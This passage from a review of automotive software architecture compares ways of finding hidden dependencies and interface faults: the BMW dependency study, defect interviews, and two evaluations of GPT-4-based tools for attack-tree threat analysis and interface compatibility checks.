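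Four BMW experts then reviewed a sample of dependencies from their own areas and had not known about 58% of them. (The paper gives the sample size as 89 in one place and 100 in another.) After looking at the signals involved, they found a plausible explanation for most of the unfamiliar dependencies. In 11% of the whole sample, they could not explain the dependency or thought it was wrong.

This system had already gone through several architectural reviews and tests, so even the responsible experts can remain unaware of many of a system's connections after such reviews. An unknown dependency is not necessarily a fault, and Vogelsang and Fuhrmann did not count faults. Their program also left out dependencies between features that share a function, because they had no information about what the function does internally. The shared clock in the example car is a hidden dependency of a similar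 kind, so a similar program might miss it.

In *A Field Study on the Elicitation and Classification of Defects for Defect Models*, Holling, Méndez Fernández and Pretschner (2016) interviewed 43 people at four companies about defects. Of these, 24 worked at a supplier that served mainly the car industry and three at a large German car manufacturer. Interviewees at all four companies reported incompatible interfaces and incomplete or inconsistent specifications. Interviewees also described signals whose range differed from the specification, and interfaces that engineers had to rework after the deadline. Because these are recollections, they show that such faults recur but not how often.

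### Language models as reviewers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, describe DefenseWeaver, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write *attack trees*, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it. DefenseWeaver needs a threat scenario and a machine-readable description of the system, including its hardware, software versions and interfaces.

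For the evaluation, seven security professionals wrote their own attack trees for four car components, a drone and a ship's navigation system. They then scored the trees from 1 to 4 on five qualities, and nobody scored their own.

| Quality | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Match with the system's configuration | 3.71 | 2.58 |

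DefenseWeaver took less than half a minute per tree on average, and the experts took 36 minutes. Some experts included components that the system did not have. Others treated two similar control units as identical and overlooked a debug interface that only one of them had. This suggests a program can make better use of a detailed description than a specialist working from experience.

But the scores are opinions about the trees. Nobody compared the trees with a list of known threats, so the study does not show how many threats either side missed. Yang and colleagues partly made up for this by testing the results on four cars with the manufacturers. They report 11 confirmed attack paths, which the companies have since fixed. In two of the 11, however, the testers connected to a debug port but got no further because the chip blocked them from reading its software. Some of the researchers work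 for security companies, and DefenseWeaver is part of commercial products, so an independent evaluation would be valuable. Like human analysts, DefenseWeaver also depends on the description it receives.

In *LLM-Based Approach for Enhancing Maintainability of Automotive Architectures*, Petrovic, Mazur and Knoll (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether two interfaces were compatible. They constructed three simple mismatches and ran the check ten times on each. The model was correct in nine runs each for two of the mismatches: one where the two programs used different number formats, and one where one program sent 50 messages a second and the other expected 100. It was correct in only three runs when both programs used the same format for the steering rate but their documentation described different steering conventions.

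That is a serious weakness, because a simple program can compare formats and rates without a language model. A reader is most useful for catching differences in meaning, such as two suppliers reading a braking request of "5" in different units. Engineers could run the check repeatedly, and if the runs were independent, five of them would give an 83% chance of at least one correct result. But Petrovic and colleagues report no test on a pair of compatible interfaces, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and each extra run might add false alarms. They also had only one example of each mismatch and no human reviewers for comparison.

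Newer models may do much better at both tasks. To find out, researchers would need to test them on descriptions with a known number of faults and on some with none.

### Models, documents or tests

Engineers disagree about which kind of evidence deserves the most trust. Some want the architecture in a form that programs can check. AADL and SysML v2 are languages for modelling systems in this way, and AUTOSAR has its own file format for describing control units and their signals. Engineers can add *contracts* to such models. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. For I3 in the example car, the contracts might be:

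- The driving computer guarantees a heartbeat every 20 ms.
- The network guarantees to deliver each heartbeat within *D* ms.
- The brake controller assumes both of these, and guarantees to release the brakes within 100 + *D* ms after the driving computer freezes.

The brakes must release within 200 ms, so *D* can be at most 100 ms. If the network designers added a queue with a 120 ms delay to the model, a program would reject the design immediately, but it would still approve the design if they added the queue only to the car.

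The BMW study is the best evidence for machine-readable models, since a short program found dependencies that the responsible experts did not know about. These dependencies had been in BMW's database all along, so storing the information is not enough. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann conclude that engineers should model dependencies earlier, as relationships between features, before architectural decisions scatter them.

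Machine-readable files can also differ from the software. At the car manufacturer in the study by Holling and colleagues, the communication between control units changed often, and each time engineers had to recreate the AUTOSAR layer that handles it. Sometimes they missed a change and then spent a lot of effort tracing strange failures. They eventually built a tool to detect missed changes. None of these studies compared the number of faults in cars designed with and without formal contracts.

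Engineers who rely on reviewed documents can cite the higher scores in the data flow diagram experiment by Schneider and colleagues. They can also cite the BMW study, where a program could list the dependencies but only people could judge which ones made sense. Similarly, somebody had to work out what the receiver was assuming in the 75 attacks that got past a working check. However, people miss a great deal. The STRIDE teams overlooked many threats, and the BMW experts were still unaware of more than half of the sampled dependencies after earlier reviews.

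Testing a vehicle can reveal faults that a review of its models and documents might miss. In one car, Yang and colleagues found a control unit that checked the integrity of software updates but installed them even when the check failed. A reviewer could have found that check on a drawing and marked it as present. But the testers had chosen their targets with the help of attack trees that DefenseWeaver had generated from the manufacturers' own descriptions, so their tests also depended on descriptions. Some interviewees in the study by Holling and colleagues described other limits of testing, saying that their test environments lacked some components and that certain faults appeared only in production.

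The argument for relying only on tests is the weakest of the three, because testers need some description to decide what to test. The choice between models and documents matters less than it seems, because a program can list the connections and people can then judge them. A manufacturer that already keeps its architecture in a database has little reason not to run such a program before a review. At BMW, such a program took three seconds to run, and reviewers could then concentrate on the dependencies that nobody could explain.
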